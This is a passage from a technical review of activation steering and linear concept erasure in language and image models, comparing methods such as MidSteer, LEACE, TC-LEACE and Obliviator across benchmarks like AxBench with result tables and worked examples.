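Gaintseva and colleagues ran a more recent toxicity experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, using MidSteer, their one-way method, to replace toxicity with helpfulness. The model, released in 2023, often refused to continue generic toxic prompts, so they used prompts that were already toxic. A classifier scored the toxicity of the answers, and a reward model scored their helpfulness. Another language model rated, from 0 to 10, how well the answers expressed four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics.

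| Edit | Strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering | 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Ordinary steering | 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| Two-way swap | 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| Two-way swap | 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

Ordinary steering, which here subtracts a multiple of the component along the steering direction, failed to reduce toxicity and badly degraded the text at high strength. MidSteer cut toxicity by about a quarter with little damage to the text. But helpfulness did not rise, so the edit suppressed one concept without visibly adding the other.

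MidSteer's condition holds exactly at a strength of 1. The best result in the table uses a strength of 5, which moves the covariance with the toxicity label five times as far as the condition requires. The theory of matching does not explain why such a large overshoot should work best.

Objects in images make a cleaner test, because there Gaintseva and colleagues used the strengths that the theory prescribes. They edited SDXL, an image generator, to turn horses into motorcycles, and measured how well the pictures matched each word with CLIP, a model that scores the fit between images and text. For prompts about horses, all the methods worked about equally well, raising the score for "motorcycle" from 49 to about 69. They differed on prompts that asked for a motorcycle in the first place:

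| Edit | Match with "motorcycle" | Match with "horse" | Change in the images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 51.8 | – |
| Ordinary steering | 52.9 | 68.3 | 212.4 |
| Two-way swap | 53.3 | 67.6 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 70.7 | 51.9 | 12.7 |

Ordinary steering and the two-way swap turned the motorcycles into horses, while MidSteer left them nearly unchanged. As measured by FID, which shows how much two sets of images differ, MidSteer also changed pictures of cows, pigs and dogs less than ordinary steering did, but it changed pictures of legislators more (27.2 against 24.6).

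When the same researchers replaced violence with peace, the trade-off was less favourable to MidSteer than their summary suggests. At the highest strength, MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, the largest reduction of any edit. But ordinary steering at that strength scored higher for peace, 96.5 against 94.0, and had the lower FID, 122.2 against 134.6, although the researchers credit MidSteer with the strongest peace score and describe ordinary steering as the more distorting method.

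### Readable and used

A probe can read a concept from a layer even if nothing after that layer depends on the concept. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the later layers use only x₂. The class is still easy to read from x₁, but LEACE and adding δ both leave x₂ unchanged, so neither edit would change the output, however strongly one applied it.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8, and the largest drop in performance came at layer 11, but linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers. The comparison is imperfect because later layers may be able to rebuild information erased in an early one. Even so, the results suggest that a researcher who chose the layer with the best probe would have picked one where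 the edit did little.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured both detection and steering for 500 concepts. The researchers used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and gave every method 144 training examples per concept. For detection, they measured each method's AUROC on texts with and without the concept. For steering, they added a multiple of the method's direction while the model answered ten instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the multiple using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

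The comparison includes two kinds of learned direction besides the probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to break activations into many features, each with its own direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the desired answers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
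| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 show no statistically significant difference in how well they detect concepts, but their steering scores are 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543, respectively. Choosing autoencoder features by detection score made detection much better and steering slightly worse. Among directions for the same concept, detection performance therefore barely predicts steering performance.

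δ beats the probe, which gives some support to EleutherAI's argument that δ is the safest direction when nobody knows how the model reads the concept. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives another reason to prefer δ. If every positive example differs from its negative partner by the same vector, averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly. A classifier may only approximate the vector's direction, and the principal component of the differences can point elsewhere. In *AxBench*, principal component analysis scored 0.105.

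Still, asking the model for the concept worked nearly four times as well as adding δ. The training data may have put δ at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma itself wrote the negative ones, in response to different instructions, so δ also contained the average difference between the two models' styles. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that this kind of contamination, by topic, style or length, can persist even in datasets that researchers have tried to balance.

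*AxBench* also tests δ as a direction and not mean-matching itself, because it adds the vector to every token, whatever its class.

### Where steering stands in 2026

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the problem with the training data in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers in each pair in response to the same instruction. They then compared 23 methods on the same Gemma models, using 15 measures that include mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

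Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. On the smaller model, at each method's best strength, adding δ raised the concept rating by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while prompting raised it by 0.96. Adding δ also lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 for prompting, so δ still did worse than prompting even with cleaner pairs. The strongest trained method, A-PSR, raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48.

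The side effects grew when Yang and colleagues switched from English instructions to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The effect of δ on the concept stayed at 0.31, while the loss of relevance rose to 0.61 and the loss of fluency to 0.58. A developer who checked only whether the concept still appeared would have concluded that the vector transferred perfectly. δ also kept a relatively large part of its effect when there were only a few training examples, as expected, since a mean is easy to estimate from a small sample.

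The survey by Wehner and colleagues, which covers more than 130 papers, however, found that editing representations tended to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning did. But many of those papers introduce an editing method, so their authors had more reason to tune it than the prompt. The two benchmarks are probably the better guide because they give every method the same concepts and judge. The ranking of the other methods is less settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in response to *AxBench* that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

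Steering requires access to a model's activations, so both benchmarks use Gemma 2, which came out in 2024. It is hard to know how the comparison would look in the strongest current models, but in *AxBench* prompting's lead over the mean difference grew with model size. Averaged over the two layers, prompting improved from 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the mean difference stayed at 0.24.

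### Inputs that move the wrong way

The effect of steering also varies a good deal between prompts, which averages hide. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested δ on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude of an assistant. They fitted a vector for each dataset on 250 examples, added it at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat, and compared the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour before and after. On average, the preference for that answer increased, but steering made it less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

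Adding the same vector raises the model's score for some questions and lowers it for others, which contradicts an assumption in EleutherAI's argument for δ, that the score is a weighted sum of the activations. If it were, adding one fixed vector would change the score by the same amount for every question. Instead, the later layers respond to the vector differently depending on the activation it is added to. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) likewise concludes that a fixed shift is too simple to capture how models represent many behaviours.

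Braun and colleagues found that the wording of the training examples had little effect on how well steering worked. They tried seven formats, with and without instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for one behaviour sometimes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosines as low as 0.07, but they steered about equally well. Success depended more on the behaviour, and steering worked best when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions and the two classes overlapped little along δ.

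Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in newer models. They used 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of δ divided by the sum of the total variances of the two classes. In the two-dimensional example this is 4/(3 + 3), or ⅔. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference against the multiple of δ they added. This slope had a correlation of 0.76 with the ratio overall, and 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

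They also built artificial activations with a known concept direction. In these, δ tended to point closer to the true direction when the ratio was higher (a rank correlation of 0.91). This suggests that steering often fails because δ misses the direction the model uses, due to either a noisy sample or other features getting mixed in.

However, part of the main correlation may be an arithmetic artifact, because a longer δ raises both the slope and the ratio. The slope measures the effect per multiple of δ, so a longer δ makes it steeper even if the model is no more sensitive to the concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not check fluency.

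These results are compatible with *AxBench*, where a direction's success at detecting a concept hardly predicted its success at steering. *AxBench* compared different directions for the same concepts, while Bhattarai and Alhanai compared different concepts using the same kind of direction. δ can work better for well-separated concepts even if the best detector for a given concept is a poor choice of steering direction.

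### Classes made of several clusters

Pairs may disagree about the direction when a class consists of several groups. Suppose that harmless text sits at (0,0), and that toxic text comes in two equally common kinds, threats at (−2,0) and obscenity at (0,−2). The toxic mean is (−1,−1), so δ is (1,1). Adding δ to the toxic points moves the threats to (−1,1) and the obscenity to (1,−1). The class means now match exactly, but each toxic point is still 1.41 units from the harmless one, down from 2. To reach it, the threats needed to move by (2,0) and the obscenity by (0,2), and δ is the average of these two shifts.

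Several studies from 2026 report such structure in real models. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used a nonlinear method to compute a separate displacement for each input and compared it with δ. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the displacements fell into distinct groups, so no single vector fits them all. *Capsule Lens* (2026) split the representations of words with several meanings into clusters and steered Qwen2.5-1.5B from one meaning towards another. Its evidence is selected examples of generated text, which show that the clusters can be useful but not how often.

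The most direct test of whether several vectors work better than one comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*. In each of the attention heads they edited, they divided the positive and the negative activations into between two and six clusters. They paired each negative cluster with a positive one, choosing the pairing whose directions agreed best with one another. For each new input, the method then picks one of these directions, for example the one that belongs to the nearest cluster. (The paper states that the directions average to δ, but this holds only if the clusters are equally large.)

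IDEEA was tested on TruthfulQA with six models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always answering "I don't know". IDEEA improved this score by 9.9% on average, and by up to 23.5%, over the best method that uses the same edit for all inputs. Some of the gain may come from IDEEA having one more setting to tune than the other methods, the number of clusters. Another reason for caution is that Makarov found that a different clustering method, at its default settings, did no better than a plain shift.

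*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses clusters to refine a single steering vector. It compares the mean directions produced by five pairs of prompts for each concept. For one concept, two of the five pairs gave directions that differed from the rest in nearly all the layers where the method filtered anything. Including them diluted the direction, and the text became incoherent before the concept was fully expressed. Leaving such pairs out helped, but the benefit varied strongly between models. The paper therefore recommends a pilot of ten matched runs for each concept, and keeping the filtered vector only if the text stays coherent and the vector's advantage grows as the edit gets stronger.

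## When equal means leave the concept readable

An eraser can meet its criterion and still leave most of a concept readable. He et al. ran LEACE on embeddings (representations that one organisation computes and others reuse) of about 160,000 celebrity photographs. For each of 85 pairs of facial attributes, they tried to erase one attribute and keep the other. On the photographs used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, a linear probe averaged about 0.55, and a small neural network averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the image model. Sampling error explains the linear probe's result, while the neural network scored high because equal means restrict only linear predictors.

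### Edits that use the true label

Some edits make a concept easier to read. Take a feature that is 1 with probability 0.75 in class 1 and with probability 0.25 in class 0, and is otherwise 0. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can predict the class from this feature with more than 75% accuracy. The mean difference δ is 0.5, so the oracle eraser adds 0.25 to the feature in class 0 and subtracts 0.25 in class 1.

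| Edit | Values in class 0 | Values in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Oracle eraser | 0.25 or 1.25 | −0.25 or 0.75 |
| Add δ to class 0 only | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0 or 1 |
| LEACE | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The oracle eraser gives both classes a mean of 0.5, but the classes no longer share any values, so a lookup table identifies the class every time. The edit increases the feature's information about the class from 0.19 bits to one bit. Steering class 0 onto class 1 has the same effect. The size of the shift depends on the label, so the fractional part of the edited feature identifies the class.

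How much this matters depends on the data. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, shifting them to a common mean makes their distributions identical. The classes are more likely to remain distinguishable when the data have fine structure. For example, pixel values are whole numbers, so a fractional shift would be detectable.

EleutherAI, which derived the oracle eraser, warns in a post that deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data in preliminary experiments. It therefore recommends ordinary LEACE whenever someone will train a network on the result. It suggests keeping the oracle eraser for models whose weights stay frozen, because such models cannot adapt to the traces. This is plausible, but the post includes no test of it.

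LEACE can't backfire in this way because it never uses the label of the input it edits. Anything a person can compute from the edited representation, they could also compute from the original by applying LEACE first. This is the data processing inequality. It limits the total information, but Ravfogel and colleagues note that it can fail for restricted families of predictors. For example, a label-free map that squares a coordinate can give a linear predictor access to a difference in variance. LEACE is affine, so it doesn't help linear predictors, or neural networks whose first layer could include the same map.

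By the same reasoning, steering with guessed labels does not backfire. When Singh and colleagues steered the biographies that a classifier had labelled male, the classifier's guess came from the representation itself, so the whole edit was a function of the representation. In the example, someone who guesses class 0 whenever the feature is 0 will turn the zeros into 0.5 and leave the ones alone, so the class is exactly as hard to guess as before. Backfiring is therefore a danger mainly for people who edit a dataset with its true labels and then train on it or publish it.

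### Classifiers stacked on classifiers

The theorem concerns a linear predictor that guesses the concept directly. People usually train a classifier to predict something else, such as a person's profession, and its answers may then reveal the concept. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, earlier work had assumed that a linear classifier's answers could not reveal it. They show that the answers can if the classifier has more than two to choose from.

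Suppose class 1 lies at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and class 0 at (−1,1) and (1,−1), with all four points equally common. Both classes have mean (0,0), so the class is linearly guarded. Suppose also that a classifier has four possible answers, one for each quadrant. Its score for the upper right quadrant is α(x₁ + x₂), with α > 0, and the other three scores use the other combinations of signs. Each score has the same average in both classes.

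The classifier then turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which is not linear. With α = 1, the probability of "upper right" is 0.78 at (1,1), 0.01 at (−1,−1) and 0.11 at both points of class 0. This probability averages 0.40 in class 1 and 0.11 in class 0, so the class means differ again. A second linear classifier can separate the classes by adding the probabilities for "upper right" and "lower left". The sum is 0.79 for every point of class 1 and 0.21 for every point of class 0, and a larger α moves these sums closer to 1 and 0.

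Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version for the case where several straight boundaries through the origin cut the space into regions, each containing members of only one class. Each region's score for a point is the sum of the point's distances from all the boundaries, where a distance counts as negative if the point and the region are on opposite sides of that boundary. Every point scores highest for its own region, which determines its class.

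If the first classifier can answer only yes or no, stacking a second one on top gains nothing. The second classifier can repeat the answer, reverse it or ignore it, and each amounts to at most one linear threshold on the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for predictors that can express only two levels of confidence. But their result assumes the representation is already guarded against such predictors, which equal means do not ensure. A threshold can be right 95% of the time on a linearly guarded representation, and a yes-or-no classifier that happened to use that threshold would reveal the class.

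One experiment removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies with RLACE, an eraser that learns a projection by competing against a linear predictor. It then trained two stacked classifiers together, solely to predict gender. A softmax with four to eight intermediate classes was enough to recover gender almost completely.

This is a worst case, because the stacked pair is in effect a small neural network whose intermediate outputs have nothing to do with professions. In the yes-or-no version of the experiment, classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it. But a language model's last step is a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens, so erasing a concept just before it doesn't guarantee that the choice of token is independent of the concept.

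### Erasing at every layer

The layers inside a network can undo an erasure in the same way. Suppose class 0 is always at 0 and class 1 is equally often at −1 and 1. Both classes have a mean of 0 and differ only in spread, so the eraser has nothing to remove. Many networks include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This raises the mean of class 1 to ½ and leaves class 0 at 0, so the next layer receives a difference in means.

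Belrose and colleagues respond by erasing the concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They go through the model in order, fitting LEACE to the inputs of the first layer, applying it, running the edited vectors through that layer, fitting LEACE to the result, and so on. The order matters because every edit changes what the later layers compute, so later erasers fitted to the unedited model would match means that no longer occur. Storing all the hidden states took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them when needed avoids this, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

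They used scrubbing to measure how much language models depend on parts of speech. They labelled the words with an automatic tagger, fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens, and tested the models on another 4 million. The table gives the bits a model needed per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies only |
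|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on part-of-speech information in linear form. They also point out that anyone using only spectral removal would have overestimated this reliance, because that method does more damage to everything else.

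LEACE may overestimate it too. The last column shows how well a predictor does if it ignores context and uses only each token's overall frequency. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than that. A model that had lost only grammatical information ought to do at least as well, so part of the loss probably comes from giving the frozen layers vectors unlike any they received in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random subspace is likely to contain much less of the variance than the directions that separate nouns from verbs.

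Scrubbing also applies only to the input to each block of the model. Within a block, a nonlinear step can still turn a difference in spread into a difference in means, and the block can use it before the next eraser removes it. Belrose and colleagues hope developers might one day scrub a concept during training, but they leave open whether training would lead the model to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

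### Equal overall, unequal within each task class

Suppose a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without seeing the images. Some images show a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has been treated, and the hospital wants to hide this. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues examined this case using 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital.

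The diagnosis alone is a good predictor of whether a patient has a tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest, so ranking patients by diagnosis predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues accept this inference because the embeddings are meant to encode the diagnosis. They want to prevent conditional leakage, which is any information the embeddings carry about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

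Global erasure doesn't prevent it, for a reason that shows up in a formula for the cross-covariance. Let Z be the tube label and Y the diagnosis, and let q be the share of images with Y = 1. For each diagnosis y, let c_y be the cross-covariance of X and Z among images with that diagnosis, m_y their mean representation and ρ_y the share of them that show a tube. Then

Σ_XZ = (1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

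The last term comes from the diagnosis, and the first two measure conditional leakage. LEACE sets the sum to zero. If the edited embeddings still separate the diagnoses on average, the last term is not zero, so the first two have to cancel it and can't both be zero. This conflict is behind the earlier example of professors, in which men ended up below women in the same occupation.

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the last term unchanged. It is ordinary LEACE with two concept labels. The first equals Z − ρ₀ for images without a pneumothorax and zero for all others, and the second equals Z − ρ₁ for images with a pneumothorax and zero for all others. The map removes at most two directions, and applying it doesn't require knowing the diagnosis. Afterwards, the overall means for patients with and without a tube still differ, by exactly the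 amount that the diagnosis implies.

The table gives AUROCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
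| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital running the usual checks would have missed this, because a linear probe fitted on the eraser's own data scored exactly 0.5, and the best attack on all patients scored 0.804, which is worse than the diagnosis alone. The linear pneumothorax classifier also changed as the theory predicts, detecting treated cases more easily than untreated ones before LEACE and less easily afterwards.

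TC-LEACE hides the tube about as well as LEACE, but a linear classifier loses only a quarter as much performance. In theory, TC-LEACE should hold a linear attacker to 0.5 within each diagnosis. It missed this because only about 100 of the images used to fit it showed a tube without a pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that they released, the linear attacker scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, and 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE. The two LEACE scores are what the formula predicts when sampling error is small.

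On the celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated. For the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss from comparing people who differ in the erased attribute. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

They also tried an older method that uses the true tube label in the same way as the oracle eraser. It increased conditional leakage in all three image models. A neural network's AUROC for predicting the tube within a diagnosis rose from 0.88 to 0.94 on RAD-DINO, and from 0.80 to 0.95 on BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model. To see how, suppose a coordinate is 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it carries no information about the tube. Its mean is 0.88 for patients with a tube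 and 0.11 for patients without one, so the oracle eraser lowers it by 0.77 for the first group relative to the second. After erasure, the coordinate differs by 0.77 between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

The purpose determines which means should match. An employer who wants men and women to have the same average score needs the overall means to agree. The hospital does not need this, since it intends to reveal the diagnosis.

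### New samples and new populations

An eraser removes the mean difference of the sample it was fitted on, and this differs from the true δ by a sampling error ξ. He and colleagues estimate how much of δ survives. They use whitened coordinates, in which the variance within each class is about 1 in every direction. With n inputs, of which a share p are in class 1, each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser deletes the direction of δ + ξ, so what remains of δ is exactly what remains of −ξ. With d coordinates, its squared length is about

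(d − 1) / (np(1 − p)).

The true δ does not appear in this formula, so a stronger concept leaves no more behind than a weaker one, as long as δ is large compared with the sampling error.

For bell-shaped classes, a linear score along the remainder would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 coordinates and equally common classes, this is 0.65 for a sample of 10,000, 0.55 for 100,000 and 0.52 for a million. If class 1 makes up only 10% of the data, it is 0.74, 0.58 and 0.53. He and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper limit because a real attacker has to estimate the direction of the remainder from their own data. In the celebrity experiment, they fitted each eraser on roughly 93,000 photographs, for which the formula gives at least 0.55. The linear attackers scored between 0.54 and 0.55.

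More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the population changes. Some changes are harmless, such as toxic text becoming rarer while each class otherwise stays the same, because the class means remain equal.

A change within the classes is more serious. In the earlier example, where 80% of the men and 20% of the women were professors, erasure left men 0.6g below women in the same occupation, where g is the remaining gap between professors and other people. If an employer then uses the same eraser on applicants of whom half the men and half the women are professors, a difference in occupation no longer offsets the 0.6g, so men score 0.6g lower on average. In general, the new difference between men and women is g times the change in the gap between their percentages of professors.

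If the mean difference changes in size or direction, the two edits can leave different remainders. When the new difference is δ′, LEACE leaves Pδ′, which is zero whenever δ′ points along the old δ. Translating class 0 by δ leaves δ′ − δ, which is zero only if δ′ = δ. In the two-dimensional example, if the difference grows from (2,0) to (3,0), LEACE still erases it, while the translation leaves (1,0). If the difference changes to (2,1) instead, LEACE leaves (½,1) and the translation leaves the smaller difference (0,1), so LEACE is not always more robust.

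### Removing more than the mean

Equal means don't prevent nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept Z, so one might aim for an edited representation X′ that is fully independent of Z. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* that such an edit can keep at most H(X|Z) of the information in X, the part that Z doesn't determine. Because the edit uses only X, the information X′ shares with X equals the information it shares with Z plus the information it shares with X once Z is known. The first term is zero because X′ is independent of Z, and the second can't exceed H(X|Z).

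Suppose that class 0 takes the value a with probability ¾ and b with probability ¼, and that class 1 takes c and d with the same two probabilities. Sending a and c to one output, and b and d to another, hides the class and keeps 0.81 bits, the maximum. Chowdhury and colleagues conjecture that reaching the maximum requires every class to have the same list of probabilities. This is true of deterministic maps, but a random map can reach the maximum without it. Suppose instead that c and d each have probability ½. One such map sends a to output 1 with probability ⅔ and to output 2 otherwise, and sends b to output 3. It sends c to output 1, and d to output 2 or 3 with equal probability. Both classes then produce the three outputs with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and anyone who knows the class can recover the original value from the output. The map keeps 0.91 bits, again the maximum.

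The limit counts information whether or not anyone can use it. If every biography in a dataset were equally likely and there were as many men as women, pairing each man's biography with any woman's would reach the limit. But if the pairs combined surgeons with dancers, a classifier could no longer predict the profession. The assumptions are also demanding, since the representation must take only finitely many values, with none shared between classes. Chowdhury and colleagues have to estimate the distributions of real embeddings. When they removed religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, their method leaked less than earlier nonlinear erasers and kept about as much of the original.

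Belrose and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear predictor without badly damaging the representation is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form. This is a worst-case argument, and there is no obvious reason why an ordinary language model would encrypt a concept such as gender.

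Equalising the means of many nonlinear features, as the fair PCA successor *KINDER* does, still lets a further nonlinear step recover the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, raise the same objection to other erasers and instead compute the features after the edit. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between the concept and a large family of functions of the edited representation. If the family is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the concept and the edited representation are independent. With two classes, HSIC is a multiple of the squared maximum mean discrepancy used in one version of fair PCA.

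Obliviator erases a concept in rounds, so researchers can measure how much task accuracy is lost in each one. In tests on BERT with three combinations of dataset and concept, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance at guessing the concept, while Obliviator brought them close to chance. Task accuracy fell less when Obliviator could use the task labels, and less on newer models than on BERT. With the task labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy on professions only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss may reflect how a particular model represents gender and profession, and not only how the two are associated in the world. The loss grew when they skewed a set of tweets so that dialect and sentiment were more closely associated. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but some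 of it would occur even with unlimited data, since removing a concept also removes whatever is associated with it.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found a similar drawback with an eraser that lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. Removing a few dimensions made the concept much harder to recover, but strong erasure often required removing a large subspace. LEACE, by comparison, removes one dimension when there are two classes.

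The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues currently offers the best trade-off on the biographies. They train it by balancing the decoder's reconstruction error against the HSIC of the encoder's output. The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict profession after each method had lowered gender accuracy to about the same level. The figures for Obliviator range from the version without profession labels to the version with them.

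| Model | Accuracy on gender | Simai and colleagues: profession | Obliviator: profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

In other experiments, classifiers trained on BERT representations after LEACE kept an accuracy of 78% to 80%, so also hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers seems to lower accuracy by roughly another five points. For Llama the erasure is incomplete, since classifiers still predict gender with 63% accuracy, when chance is a little over 50%.

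The autoencoder provably keeps as much information as possible if it achieves both perfect reconstruction and perfect independence from the concept, but training only approximates these. The proof also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept, which is false for biographies because men and women are unevenly spread across professions. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small violations of this assumption did only a little harm. The company d_model has announced that AI agents designed erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small edits, but the announcement gives no figures.

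A practical drawback of the autoencoder is that the erased output has new coordinates, which the later layers of a language model can't process. It suits people who will train new classifiers. To steer a model, Simai and colleagues decode the output twice, once as toxic and once as harmless, and add the difference to the original hidden state. They compared this with the affine maps on Qwen2.5-7B, at strengths that kept the text about equally relevant to the prompt:

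| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Mean-matching | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| MiMiC | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Autoencoder | 0.074 | 3.81 |

At the strongest settings, MiMiC and the autoencoder both reduced toxicity to 0.018, with perplexities of 7.66 and 6.86 respectively. Nonlinear steering is therefore somewhat better here, but matching means and covariances already achieves most of the reduction.

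Full independence would not solve the hospital's problem either. As He and colleagues prove, if the concept and the task are associated, a representation that is independent of the concept but still informative about the task must leak the concept among people with the same task label. This leak can also occur without any association. Suppose the task label Y and the concept Z are independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is then independent of Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work out Z exactly.
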